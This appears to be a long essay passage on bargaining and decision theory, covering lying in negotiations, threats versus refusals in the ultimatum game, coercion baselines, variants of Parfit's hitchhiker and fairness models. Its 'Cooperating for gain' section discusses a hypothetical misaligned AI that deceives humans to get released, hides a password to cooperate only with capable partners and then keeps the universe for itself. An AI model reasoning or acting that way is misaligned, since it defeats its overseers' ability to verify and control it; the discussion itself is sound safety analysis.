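In the first bargain, the procedure must pick Q if both are honest, because Q is the only symmetrical Pareto-optimal result. Suppose Bob lies and says that Q is worth only 0.4 to him. Given the stated values, the procedure can pick P, Q, R, a lottery between P and Q or a lottery between Q and R. If it picks P or a lottery between P and Q, Bob actually gets more than 0.95, so he gains by lying. To avoid rewarding him, it must pick Q, R or a lottery between them.

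In the second bargain, the procedure must pick T if both are honest, which gives Ann 0.55. If Ann lies by overstating the value of Q and S to her, the stated values match those in the first bargain after Bob's lie. The procedure uses only the stated values, so it must again pick Q, R or a lottery between them. Each of these outcomes gives Ann a true value of at least 0.6, so she gains by lying. Any procedure that avoids rewarding Bob's lie therefore rewards Ann's.

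Yudkowsky says he proposed his rule in response to this proof. The rule gives up Pareto optimality when people disagree about fairness. After an offer of $4, for example, they lose the whole $10 about 17% of the time. In return, neither gains by exaggerating what they consider fair. He wanted bargainers to lose as little money as possible while still having no reason to exaggerate.

In the comments on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness*, Armstrong suggested a compromise that loses less money than Yudkowsky's rule. Each person gets what the other considers that person's fair share. If the proposer thinks 6:4 is fair and the responder thinks 5:5 is, he gets $5, she gets $4 and they lose $1. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they average $4.99 and $3.33 and lose $1.68. But under Armstrong's compromise, the proposer's opinion affects only what the responder gets, so he could claim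 that she deserves $1, out of spite or to extract a concession, without losing any money himself. One commenter argued that even a tiny penalty, like the one in Yudkowsky's rule, would discourage this.

Neither proposal stops the car buyer from lying about what the car is worth to him. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) showed that under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a liar who knows the other side's preferences can get almost any outcome that is better for both than no deal, by claiming that the alternatives are worthless to him. If the buyer convinced the owner that he valued the car at only $5,002, he could get it for $5,001. If both sides lie this way, they usually end up with no deal.

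In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extended the result to all bargaining solutions. Under any of them, a liar who knows the other side's preferences can pick any outcome that the solution would give to some possible partner. Giving up Pareto optimality does not by itself prevent this. He thought lying was useless only under variants of picking one person at random to decide everything, and these allow little gain from trade. He also suggested finding out what the other side really values, hiding one's own preferences, or dealing with many people so that no single lie works on all of them. The car owner could ask what the buyer offered for similar cars, or not tell him the least she would accept.

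### Rolling the die

The rule also needs a random draw that the other side can trust. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the head of risk analytics at a financial-technology company describes using the method before an annual performance review. The employee told the boss that the chance of staying was 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed.

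The boss did not see the roll, because the employee did not want to reveal an unlucky result before looking for another job. The employee offered instead to publish a digital fingerprint of the number that would generate the roll, so the boss could later check that the number had not changed. The boss did not think this was necessary. Even with the check, the employee could have tried different numbers until one gave a convenient result, and then published its fingerprint. Letting the boss add a number of their own after the employee published the fingerprint would prevent this.

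This shows that one boss tolerated the method, but not that the announcement improved the rating. An employee who wanted to stay could also have ignored an unlucky roll without anyone knowing. One reader warned that colleagues less used to probabilities might see the announcement as a nasty trick and stop trusting the person who made it.

The proposer must not be able to predict the responder's die roll either. If he could predict both her policy and the roll, he would offer the lowest whole-dollar amount, from $1 up, that she was going to accept. With the formula for $10, he would average about $7.72 and she would average $2.28.

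Repeated offers create a similar problem. Suppose he offers $1 and, if she refuses, returns with $5. If she applies the rule to each offer separately, he averages $7.21. Commenters on *How to Give in to Threats Without Incentivizing Them* suggested that she could refuse every opening offer and apply the rule only to the last one. But she may not know which offer is the last. If she refuses to reopen talks after a final offer fails, she may lose a good deal with someone who honestly returns with a better offer after his other plans fell through.

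## What separates a refusal from a threat

A responder who turns down low offers, whether every time or at random, plans to make the proposer poorer at her own expense so that he will offer more. This closely resembles a *threat*, which is roughly a conditional plan to harm someone, and oneself as well, to change what they do. In July 2026, people interested in decision theory discussed the resemblance online. Many of them accepted both that one should refuse unfair offers, because proposers who foresee the refusal won't make them, and that one should never make threats or give in to them, because giving in shows other people that threats work.

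The participant who raised the puzzle illustrated the second maxim with someone who threatens to end a relationship unless their partner does the dishes at once. People make this threat to partners they expect to obey. If a partner is known to laugh at such threats, people don't make them, because they would have to either back down or break up over the dishes. In the bargaining case, a proposer plans to keep $9 and offer $1. He wants money and has no wish to hurt the responder. She tells him that unless he offers $5, neither of them will get anything. Refusing $1 would cost her money, and she makes the threat only because she expects him to give in. If the partner should ignore the ultimatum about the dishes, why shouldn't the proposer ignore this one?

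Another participant replied that the maxim about unfair offers applies only when the proposer is good at predicting the responder, and that nobody advises people to refuse to hand their wallets to armed muggers. The person who had raised the puzzle objected that the children in Yudkowsky's novel refuse unfair offers from one another though none of them predicts perfectly, and that people apply "don't negotiate with terrorists" to human terrorists. Restricting the maxims to good predictors also would not remove the conflict, because a proposer and a responder who predict each other perfectly can still have this argument.

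### Four ways to draw the line

Any definition of a threat has to deal with at least three cases. One responder refuses $2 out of $10 because she is holding out for $5. Another refuses anything under $9. A mugger says he will shoot his victim unless she hands over her wallet. Assume both responders care only about money and the mugger would not otherwise want to shoot anyone.

| A plan is a threat if | Refusing $2 | Refusing anything under $9 | The mugger's demand |
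|---|---|---|---|
| it would leave the other person worse off than no dealings at all | No | No | Yes |
| the agent would not carry it out if it influenced nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it claims more than a fair share | No | Yes | Yes |
| society does not accept the consequence as legitimate | No | No | Yes |

By one test, a demand is a threat if carrying it out would leave the other person worse off than if the two had never met. A proposer who never meets a responder has nothing to divide, so a refusal leaves him no worse off. The mugger's victim would have kept both her wallet and her health if she had never met him. This test separates the mugger from the two responders, but it treats a demand for $9 the same as a demand for $5. It also excuses some demands that most people would call extortion. Suppose a passer-by will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if the child's father pays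 him $1,000. The child would drown without him, so the test counts his demand as an offer rather than a threat. People object because they think he should save the child for nothing.

The second test concerns the agent's purpose. A bank that repossesses a house wants its money back, and it would repossess even if no other borrower ever heard about it. Its warning that it will do so is therefore not a threat. A character in Yudkowsky's novel applies this distinction to his own plans. He would rather destroy the universe than let Hell continue, and he realises that the gods might offer to reform Hell to stop him. He tries not to let this possibility affect his plans, because the gods would ignore a plan meant to extract concessions.

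By this standard both responders are making threats, since neither would turn down money if doing so influenced nobody. A responder who is too proud to take $2 is not making a threat, although she says and does the same things. A man who loves blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave one alone is not making a threat either, because he would blow it up even if that influenced nobody. If everyone used this test, people would have a reason to acquire a taste for destruction so that others would treat their threats as offers. One could count a taste as part of a threat if someone acquired it to influence others, but then one would need to know how each person came to have their tastes.

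The test also classifies much ordinary commerce as threats. Suppose a dealer buys the right shoe of an antique pair because he knows a collector who owns the left one. He has no use for the shoe, and the collector wishes he had left it in the shop for her to buy. He then vows not to sell for less than $20, though he would make a profit at $19.99. The purchase and the vow make sense only because of their effect on her, but few people would call them threats.

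One test is whether a plan claims more than a fair share, and it gives the answers most people probably expect in all three cases. The responder who wants $5 is asking for half, the one who wants $9 is asking for too much, and the mugger has no claim to the wallet. However, the test doesn't account for how someone enforces a demand. A lender who threatens to break a borrower's legs unless she repays the $50 she owes him is asking only for what he is due. People also disagree about what share is fair. One participant in the July discussion argued that a proposer so deep in debt that only $8 could save him would be justified in insisting on $8.

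Another participant reserved the word "threat" for consequences that the wider culture considers illegitimate. "Pay me or I'll hit you" is a threat because people aren't allowed to hit each other at will, but "If you break into my house, I'll call the police" is not. This definition usefully exempts criminal punishment, which otherwise looks very much like a threat, since a state pays to harm offenders partly so that other people will obey the law. The same participant also classed a demand for $9 as a threat and a demand for $5 as acceptable. But the consequence in both cases is no deal, and most societies let people walk away from a deal for almost any reason, so only the idea of a fair share separates the two demands.

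Societies can also accept terrible things. Where slavery is legal, an owner's neighbours may consider it legitimate for him to beat a slave. The participant suggested asking instead which consequences make society a better place to live in, but said they didn't know how to decide that.

### Choosing the default

Each of these tests compares a plan with some idea of how things would or should otherwise go. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this comparison central to the study of coercion in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the comparison is hard to avoid because threats and offers have the same logical form. In both, one person will bring about a consequence if and only if another person does something. For example, a robber could say "Your money or your life," but so could a company selling a life-saving drug.

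Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the outcome the recipient likes less compares with a default, or *baseline*. For a robber's victim, that outcome is keeping her valuables but being hurt. Normally she could keep them without being hurt, so the robber has made a threat. For a travel agent's customer, the less attractive outcome is paying nothing and getting no holiday. That would have happened anyway, so the agent has made an offer.

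Whether a demand is a threat can depend on the default alone. Suppose a leaking pipe will do $300 of damage to a kitchen, and a plumber offers to fix it for $100. Next door the pipe is sound, but a vandal says he will break it, also causing $300 of damage, unless he gets $100. Both homeowners must choose between losing $100 and losing $300. The plumber is making an offer because the first kitchen would have flooded without him, and the vandal is making a threat because the second would have stayed dry.

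In the ultimatum game, at least three defaults are plausible. If the default is that the two players never meet, refusing $2 takes nothing from the proposer. If the default is what responders usually do, and most accept $2, the proposer could have expected to keep $8, so a responder who announces that she will refuse is threatening him. If the default is an equal split, her refusal would leave him $5 worse off and his "take $2 or get nothing" would leave her at least $3 worse off, so each is threatening the other. Similarly, when firefighters strike, the city and the union may accuse each other of endangering the public.

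Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave would be the moral one.

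The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ. But if they always matter, almost anything can become a threat. Customers would like free electricity, so a power company would be threatening them by cutting off those who don't pay. Employees would like to be paid for doing nothing, so an employer would be threatening them by paying only those who work.

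Another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, objected that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the consequences of an action with what they would be if the person making the proposal contributed nothing to them. Without the slave's owner there would be no beating, so the owner's proposal is a threat. Without the merchant there would be no goods, so his is an offer. But without the passer-by at the pond the child would drown, so Frankfurt's baseline makes the passer-by's proposal an offer too, which is the same problem the test of no dealings has.

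### Whether game theory can supply it

Game theorists describe a situation by listing the players, what each can do and how much each values every result. Once the plumber and the vandal have made their proposals, the homeowners face choices with identical values. A fuller description would include the vandal's earlier option of staying at home, but someone would still have to label that option "doing nothing", because mathematically it is a move like any other. Since these labels are arbitrary, a commitment to blackmail people and a commitment to ignore blackmail can have the same mathematical description.

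Adding fairness to the numbers is no easier. One participant in the July discussion imagined Alice and Bob dividing apples. Alice suggests an equal split. Bob says that each apple is worth two units to him and only one to her, but he may just be using a different scale. He could also say that he is hungrier, and she could answer that he is heavier. The participant concluded that fairness has to come from outside game theory. Another found it plausible that fairness depends on details that game theorists normally leave out, though one might have hoped to derive it from the game itself.

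An attempt to design a bargaining rule that resists threats ran into the same problem. Under an older rule for players who can pay each other, a player can gain by inventing worse ways to hurt the others. The new rule averages the results of having the players take the initiative in different orders, with each paying the others the least that will get them to go along. If one player acquires a button that destroys a fixed amount of another player's wealth whatever the other does, the division stays the same. But she can still gain from a button that hurts him only when he doesn't give her what she wants. Her profit depends on how much she gets out of him, not on how badly she could hurt him, so the rule does limit what she can gain by threatening him.

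A reader of the proposal questioned whether anyone should want complete immunity to threats. Like an extortionist, someone who can defend her gold against a burglar makes one of his options worse unless he does what she wants. A rule that ignored her ability to defend the gold would reward the burglar. To distinguish her from an extortionist, the rule would have to take into account that the gold was hers to begin with, which brings back the problem of the default.

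One possible answer is that people call a demand blackmail when they have already concluded they should resist it. A homeowner who pays the plumber encourages more people to become plumbers, which is useful to her, but if she pays the vandal, she encourages vandals. On this view, the default roughly summarises which behaviour one wants to encourage. This fits most of the examples, but it makes "don't give in to blackmail" much less helpful as advice, since people have to work out what to resist before they can apply it.

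### Boulders, fields and machines

A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling toward her, and nobody would say she was giving in to it. Boulders can't respond to incentives, so swerving won't cause more of them to roll into the road. Likewise, the farmer with the poor field can take the crop without giving anyone a reason to make the field less fertile.

The case is different if someone made the opponent unresponsive because they expected people to yield, as with the robot designed to refuse anything below $9. Like the field, the robot can't adjust its behavior, but its designer could have built something else. Yudkowsky suggests offering it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that it averages slightly less than the $5 its designer could have got by bargaining normally.

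A proposer may not know whether a robot was built to exploit him or exists by accident. Suppose some of his opponents are accidental robots, which would exist whatever he did, and the rest are people who will build a robot only if they foresee that it will earn them more than $5. If he always gives in, everyone gets $9 and he keeps $1. If he gives in 55% of the time, he averages 55 cents against the accidental robots, but a robot would now earn the people less than $5, so they bargain normally and leave him $5. The second policy is better for him once the people make up more than about a tenth of his opponents.

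Companies can get some of the same benefit without building anything. One commenter gave the example of customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate and whose job is to send complainants away with nothing. The company put the clerk there and gains when customers give up, so a customer's opponent is the company, though she may think arguing with the clerk is as pointless as arguing with a boulder. The general test is whether anybody benefits from her giving in and could have foreseen that she would. People therefore have a reason to disguise their tactics as accidents or fixed rules, and customers will sometimes be fooled.

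### Giving in some of the time

The policy for robots is to give in to more than half of their demands. In some games, a policy based on the same principle means giving in almost every time. Suppose two drivers are playing Chicken. If both go straight, each loses 100 points. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 5 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. Suppose also that both think it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2 points.

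Now one driver commits to going straight. If the other always swerves, he gets 5 points and has good reason to do it again. If she swerves 97% of the time, he averages 1.85 points, slightly less than he would have got from the coin toss, so committing leaves him worse off even though she nearly always gives in.

When her policy doesn't deter him, she loses 3.97 points on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved. If every driver would commit against someone who always swerves, her policy is better for her only if it persuades about half of them to toss the coin instead. The proposer with the robots needed to influence only a tenth of his opponents because he lost so little when a deal failed.

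A participant in the July discussion would treat a responder who refuses anything below $8 in the same way. If the proposer offers $8 slightly less than 62.5% of the time and $5 otherwise, her demand earns her slightly less on average than accepting $5 would. He still averages almost $1.25, whereas he would get nothing by always offering $5. The participant was willing to call both her demand and his response threats, and concluded that any theory that forbids all threats, or ever giving in to them, is not optimal.

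The person who raised the puzzle agreed that refusing unfair offers some of the time is reasonable, but thought this conceded the point. If a refusal is a threat and proposers ought to take it into account, then people should sometimes give in to threats, contrary to the maxim that they never should. Another participant answered that if every possible refusal counts as a threat, the only choices left are to threaten or to surrender completely. That is a good reason to define threats more narrowly, but it doesn't establish what the narrower definition should be.

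The objection is right about the maxim "never give in" as people usually state it, because a driver who followed it would crash every time someone committed to going straight. Swerving 97% of the time preserves the maxim's rationale, which is that people should not gain by making threats. The driver can follow this policy without deciding whether the other driver has made a threat, but he needs a figure for what the other driver would have gained from fair dealing, and that figure is another kind of default.

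A mugger's fair gain is nothing. Suppose he wants $100 and shooting someone would be as bad for him as losing $900. To keep him from profiting on average, his victim would have to refuse at least 10% of the time and risk being shot. This could protect her only if he chose his victims by predicting what they would do. A mugger who stops a stranger usually knows only how people in general react, and one victim's policy hardly affects that general pattern, so she should hand over the wallet.

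## Whether to pay someone who would have helped anyway

The driver in the usual hitchhiker story cares only about money, so he leaves behind anyone who won't pay. Many real drivers would stop for a dying stranger without being promised a reward. A traveller who pays only because her willingness to pay got her the ride seems to have no reason to pay these drivers.

### The Decent Driver

In *danielw's shortform*, the online poster danielw questions whether logical decision theories give better advice about real-world problems, and devised a case called Parfit's Decent Driver to argue that they can give worse advice.

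Derek finds Will, whom he knows well, dying of thirst beside an empty road. Driving Will to town would cost Derek $5, but Derek values saving a life, and the good impression it makes, at $6, so he would gain $1 by taking Will for free. Will values his life at $1,000,000 and keeping a promise at $200. Derek knows these values and how Will makes decisions. He names a non-negotiable price and offers a ride only if Will promises to pay it. Derek would rather leave Will to die than break his word by dropping this condition, so he names only prices that he foresees Will paying.

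If Will follows causal decision theory, his only reason to pay once the ride is over is his attachment to promises, so Derek asks for $199.99. If Will follows functional decision theory, he compares paying with dying in the desert, so Derek can ask for $1,000,199.99. Will then pays a million dollars more for the same ride and ends up one cent better off than if nobody had found him. danielw concludes that if Will could choose his decision theory knowing he would meet Derek, he would choose the causal one. danielw also finds the causal result fairer, because a passenger shouldn't have to pay a million dollars for a ride that costs $5 to provide.

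A commenter objected that if Will followed functional decision theory, he would refuse to pay anything. Derek would foresee this when setting the price and, since he would rather drive Will for nothing than leave him, would ask for nothing. Will would then do better than if he followed causal decision theory. danielw replied that Will can't reason this way because he doesn't know how Derek sets the price. Will believes that a driver leaves behind anyone who won't pay, as in the standard story. The commenter answered that the problem is unfair because Will thinks he is in Parfit's hitchhiker when he is in an ultimatum game. danielw accepted that functional decision theory would win for someone who always knew as much as the other side, but said that people rarely do. Amazon, for example, knows more about its customers than they know about it.

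Will pays mostly because, in the story, he is certain of something false about Derek. At a price that leaves him a gain of one cent, he should refuse if he thinks there is more than about one chance in 100 million that Derek would take him anyway. A traveller with ordinary doubts would set a limit, perhaps a few thousand dollars, that covers what most selfish drivers want. danielw grants that Derek would then ask for less, but thinks he would still get more from a functional Will than from a causal one. That seems right whenever the driver knows how much the traveller will pay and the traveller doesn't know how little the driver would accept.

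The result reverses if Derek dislikes Will. Suppose saving Will is worth −$195 to Derek and the trip costs $5, so he needs more than $200 to stop. A causal Will won't pay that much and dies, while a functional Will gets home. An enforceable contract could also change the result, because Derek could then charge a causal Will as much as a functional one, though danielw expects that an American court would throw out a million-dollar price for a short drive as unconscionable.

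### When payment makes no difference

Derek is willing to drive the traveller for nothing but demands money first. Another driver might be kind enough to take her without asking for money. If he would have done so whatever her policy on paying was, paying him gains her nothing.

Soares makes the same point in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, using a variation on Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever the agent is going to do. A functional agent takes both, since leaving the $1,000 behind would gain it nothing. In the original problem, the agent leaves the $1,000 as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Similarly, the agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

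A traveller who follows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, treats the kind driver like the rock. If she wants only to be alive and as rich as possible, she pays the selfish driver $1,000 and the kind one nothing.

But she has to be very sure that a driver is kind before she refuses to pay him. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, and the selfish drivers predict her perfectly. If she can't tell the drivers apart, refusing to pay $1,000 is better for her only if fewer than one driver in 1,000 is selfish. The threshold for a $20 payment is one in 50,000. So the kind driver loses his payment only if he has made his kindness obvious, for instance by driving dozens of penniless strangers to town.

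Many people would call it ungrateful not to pay the kind driver. The philosopher Claudia Card, following Thomas Hobbes, holds that the basic obligation of gratitude is not to give a benefactor good cause to regret having helped. On her view, a person becomes indebted only for help that is costly, takes unusual effort or matters a great deal to the person who receives it. A rescue from the desert qualifies. But the kind driver may not have cause for regret. If he was willing to spend $10 on fuel to save a stranger, he got what he wanted. He might reasonably regret helping, though, if he learned that she pays drivers who care nothing for her.

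Berkovski (2014) argues that goodwill does not call for a proportionate reward. Goodwill that amounts to love should require no reward. Goodwill that is merely disinterested concern is part of reciprocal relationships, but Berkovski thinks gratitude has no place in those either. This disagreement is about what the traveller owes the driver. She may still have a practical reason to pay him if how she pays drivers affects how many of them are kind.

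### Three ways of paying drivers

The numbers in this example are invented. A rescue costs any driver $10. Forty percent of drivers would help unpaid, and the other 60% stop only for money. Travellers can tell the two groups apart, and drivers know in advance how travellers pay. The last two columns show each driver's gain or loss in money.

| Payment rule | Traveller's average cost | Kind driver | Selfish driver |
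|---|---|---|---|
| $20 to selfish drivers, nothing to kind ones | $12 | −$10 | +$10 |
| $20 to everyone | $20 | +$10 | +$10 |
| $20 to kind drivers, $10 to selfish ones | $14 | +$10 | $0 |

Paying only the drivers who need it is the cheapest of the three, because 40% of rides are free. It also makes a kind driver $20 worse off than a selfish one for doing the same thing. Paying everyone $20 removes that gap and costs the traveller $8 more on average. Paying kind drivers more costs only $2 more than the cheapest rule and reverses the gap, so that kindness earns a driver an extra $10. (A selfish driver who gets $10 only breaks even, so he might want another cent.)

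Now suppose that drivers slowly adopt whichever motive pays better. If travellers pay only selfish drivers, the share of kind drivers falls, and the average cost of a ride rises by $2 for every ten percentage points lost. Once no kind drivers are left, every ride costs $20, so travellers save nothing compared with paying every driver from the start.

A traveller without money loses much more. When 40% of drivers are kind, she has a 78% chance that at least one of the first three will stop for her, but nobody will stop when none are kind.

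By the same arithmetic, rewarding kindness could break even within three trips. Suppose the share of kind drivers falls by ten points after each trip when travellers pay only selfish drivers. The first three trips cost $12, $14 and $16, for a total of $42. If paying kind drivers more than selfish ones keeps the kind share at 40%, three trips also cost $42, and every later trip is cheaper than it would have been without the reward. But if the reward leads more drivers to become kind, the traveller pays the higher rate more often and her average cost also rises towards $20, though by then even a stranger with no money can get a ride.

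The third rule is appealing partly because it cuts the selfish drivers' pay from $20 to $10, which has nothing to do with kindness. Paying everyone $10 would close the gap and cost the traveller less than any rule in the table, but she can do this only if selfish drivers accept $10. If they hold out for $20, as a responder might in the ultimatum game, she has to pay it or stay where she is. Travellers can pay kind drivers less because kind drivers don't hold out.

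### When the choice of rule matters

All the consequences of the first rule's gap depend on drivers' motives responding to money. They might respond because people imitate whoever does well, because parents raise their children to succeed, or through natural selection. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* treats situations like the hitchhiker's as filters, since only a mind that would pay after the rescue gets out of the desert alive. If genes encode how their carriers decide, only genes for minds that would pay get through repeated filters of this sort. The post applies the idea to parents who sacrifice a great deal to look after their children.

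A payment rule could filter drivers in the same way, but probably much more weakly. Someone who meets one stranded traveller in his life loses $10 once, and his kindness may bring him friends who are worth far more. The illustration assumes, without evidence, that kind drivers become rarer when they earn less, and that this happens fast enough to matter. A higher payment also might not make drivers kinder. Some might only pretend to be kind, and others might help for the money and stop when the payments stopped.

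A traveller who is rescued once saves $8 on average by paying only selfish drivers instead of everyone, and if drivers become less kind afterwards, other people are worse off. She has a selfish reason to reward kind drivers only if she expects to need many more rides and her payments noticeably affect how drivers behave. If thousands of travellers use the road, her $20 hardly affects drivers' behaviour, even though all the travellers would be better off with more kind drivers. A functional traveller might count the payments of everyone who reasons as she does, but those payments influence drivers only if there are enough such travellers.

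Drivers must also know the rule before it can influence them. They only need to hear how travellers usually pay, and needn't read a particular traveller's face as the selfish driver in the desert did. If payments are secret, motives are fixed, or the traveller will never need another ride, her choice of rule has no effect on future kindness. In those cases, a functional traveller who cares only about her own money should pay nothing to a driver she knows to be kind.

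Other people may also judge the traveller by how she treats a driver who would have helped anyway. Soares imagines a world in which 10% of an agent's opponents are rocks marked "cooperate". The other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with the rocks, so a functional agent cooperates with the rocks too. On the desert road, some selfish drivers might stop only for travellers who would also pay a kind driver. Paying the kind 40% of drivers $20 each costs the traveller $8 on average. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her and only one car will pass, paying kind drivers is worthwhile if more than one driver in 125,000 would otherwise leave her behind, provided no driver is less willing to stop because she makes such payments.

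In an online discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one commenter proposed judging players by this test, and thought people already do something similar because they dislike anyone who takes advantage of the innocent. Another pointed out that the test would count functional agents as offenders. Soares doubts that minds which punish such behaviour are common enough to restrain the powerful AI systems he has in mind. Such minds might well be common enough to restrain people in a small town where drivers gossip.

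Kind helpers may get some compensation in the form of gratitude. HCPLive's *Unconditional Offers to Help Demonstrate More Gratitude* describes an experiment in which half the participants could offer help to the other half, either for free or on condition of full or taxed repayment. The game was anonymous, and each pair played once. People who received unconditional offers felt more grateful and thought better of the helpers' motives. If drivers value thanks, the kind driver's true loss is less than $10, but the experiment doesn't measure how much money gratitude is worth to them.

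### Contracts that nobody signed

A driver who wants payment may be unable to ask for it because the traveller is unconscious. Suppose he would stop for $20, and she would gladly have promised it if she had been awake. One online writer called this kind of agreement a *counterfactual contract*. The helper works out what the other person would have agreed to and acts on it, and the person helped decides afterwards whether to honour it. If drivers can foresee that unconscious travellers will pay when they wake up, selfish drivers have a reason to stop for them.

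In the simplest example, a stranger offers to give Alice $3 if her friend first pays him $1, and the friend can't call her to ask. If Alice gives the friend $2 afterwards, each of them is $1 better off. If she keeps all $3, her friend has less reason to accept such an offer next time. Street performers also rely on being rewarded afterwards, because they perform before anyone has agreed to pay. Similarly, a cyclist who donates towards a finished bike path encourages people to build another.

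Paying can make sense even when the helper guesses wrong. Suppose Alice's roommate buys her an $8 burrito. The burrito is worth $12 to her if she wants one and nothing if she doesn't, and he knows only that there is a 75% chance she will. If she repays him only when she wants it, he loses $2 on average and will probably stop buying them. If she repays him every time, he breaks even and she gains $1 on average. She would have agreed to this in advance, so she has a reason to pay even when she doesn't want the burrito.

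If the chance were only 50%, she would lose $2 on average by always repaying him, and she wouldn't have agreed. Under such a contract, she judges her roommate by whether his guess was sensible given what he knew. She should repay someone who made a good investment for her that failed, but not someone who bought her a lottery ticket. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can naturally describe themselves as grateful to someone who tried to help and failed. But if Alice accepts every excuse, her roommate has little reason to find out what she likes.

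A mugger can't use this argument, because his victim would never have signed a contract that let him threaten her. The writer applies the argument to a stranger who tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, he would have paid $10,000 to anyone he predicted would hand over the $100 after tails. Agreeing before the toss is worth $4,950 on average, so the writer thinks a person who can afford the $100 should pay it after tails. An updateless agent would also pay. The same dispute arises over whether to refuse $2 after a policy of holding out has failed.

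Asking what contract the two would have signed is less helpful with the kind driver. He would have agreed to drive the traveller for nothing, and she would have agreed to pay him nearly everything she had. Both would also have accepted any price in between, so the question doesn't settle what she should pay. She might choose to cover his $10 because she would have thought that fair beforehand, but this relies on a view about fairness as well as on what they would have signed.

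It is often simpler to ask people first than to guess what they would have signed. A commenter on the proposal asked why people who want a public good such as a bike path shouldn't collect the money before they build it. But the unconscious traveller can't be asked, and neither can future generations, who may inherit both a park and the debt that paid for it.

### Cooperating for gain

Soares wrote his post to correct people who expect functional agents to be friendly to one another. His main example is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would cooperate with a similar agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperating gets it more paperclips. Some people had suggested that it would also leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. Soares thinks it would do so only if it expected more paperclips as a result.

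The humans are in the driver's position. They decide whether to release the system, and it decides later whether to pay them, say with half the universe. If they release it because it seems trustworthy enough, or because a rival is about to release another one, their decision doesn't depend on whether it would pay. The system can then keep everything, as the functional traveller does with a kind driver. Humans who put the chance of payment at 50% might still think releasing it was a good bet, since they would get a quarter of the universe on average. Soares replies that the same reasoning would lead them to release many systems that would betray them, because they can't tell the difference.

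Payment would be worthwhile only if the humans understood the system well enough to tell whether it would keep its side of the bargain. The system would have an even stronger incentive to fool them. For example, it might hide a password in a part of its code that only a more capable partner could find, then cooperate with partners who found it and betray everyone else. Soares adds that people who could verify such a bargain could more easily build a system that helped them unconditionally.

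A smaller payment is easier to justify. Suppose the system has promised a share *s* of everything it could control, and *p* is the probability that the humans would have kept it locked up if it were going to break its promise. Paying leaves it with 1 − *s*. A policy of not paying leaves it with everything if the humans' decision didn't depend on payment and nothing if it did, for an average of 1 − *p*. It therefore does better by paying when *p* is greater than *s*. To justify withholding half the universe, it only has to think the humans would more likely than not have released it anyway, but to justify withholding a single star system, it has to be almost certain. Soares estimates that reaching that certainty would take about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, and he thinks a superintelligence could get it by studying how the humans decided.

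One commenter accepted Soares's reasoning about large shares but thought a misaligned AI was still somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. The commenter warned that even then, the AI might kill a great many of them in a conflict or in a race against other AI systems. Soares concedes that small gifts are easier to get than large ones. His argument is less convincing for small gifts because it relies on the AI being extraordinarily certain.

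A functional agent can still be kind. The theory covers how an agent should pursue its goals, and one of those goals may be that other people do well. A traveller who cares about the driver can pay him just to benefit him, even if she knows that he would have stopped without being paid and that nobody will hear about it. A causal traveller who cares about him has the same reason to pay.

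## How people respond to one another's intentions

To judge what to expect from travellers, drivers need to know how people respond to kindness and selfishness. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) reviews experiments on whether strangers reward and punish one another at their own expense. In the gift exchange game, an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to make. A worker who cared only about money would do the minimum whatever the wage. In most versions, a sizeable share of workers, often around 40%, work harder for higher wages. Employers seem to foresee this, because they offer much lower wages when the experimenter fixes the effort in advance.

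Punishment can change behaviour even more. In another game, players can keep their money or put some of it into a fund that benefits the whole group. By the last round, about three-quarters of them typically contribute nothing. But when players in groups of four could pay to reduce one another's earnings, they contributed about 75% of their money on average. The less a player gave, the more the others punished him.

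These results show that people reward and punish, but not what they are responding to. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 might dislike having less than the proposer, resent what he tried to do, or want him to have less money because she has concluded that he is a nasty person. Economists have built a separate model for each explanation.

### Inequality, intentions and character

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a model of *inequality aversion* in 1999. For two people, a person's utility is

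own money − *α* × (how far behind she is) − *β* × (how far ahead she is)

where *β* is no larger than *α*, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. If the responder accepts $2, she ends up $6 behind, so her utility is 2 − 6*α*. If she refuses, her utility is zero. She therefore refuses if her *α* is above one-third. To refuse $4 she would need an *α* above 2, which helps explain why people accept $4 more often. The other parameter, *β*, explains generosity. In a dictator game, where the recipient has to take whatever the other player gives, a dictator with a *β* above one-half shares equally.

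Only the final amounts matter in this model, so a responder should treat an offer of $2 the same way whether the proposer chose it, had no alternative or flipped a coin.

Matthew Rabin's 1993 model is about intentions, meaning the outcomes people try to bring about. The responder judges the proposer by comparing what he gives her with what he could have given her:

kindness = (what she gets − the fair amount) / (the most she could have got − the least)

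Rabin set the fair amount halfway between the most and the least that the other person could have given the responder, leaving out any option that was worse for both of them than some other option. The responder's utility is her own money plus his kindness × (1 + her kindness to him). If his kindness is negative, she gains utility by being unkind in return, and if it is zero, she considers only her own money.

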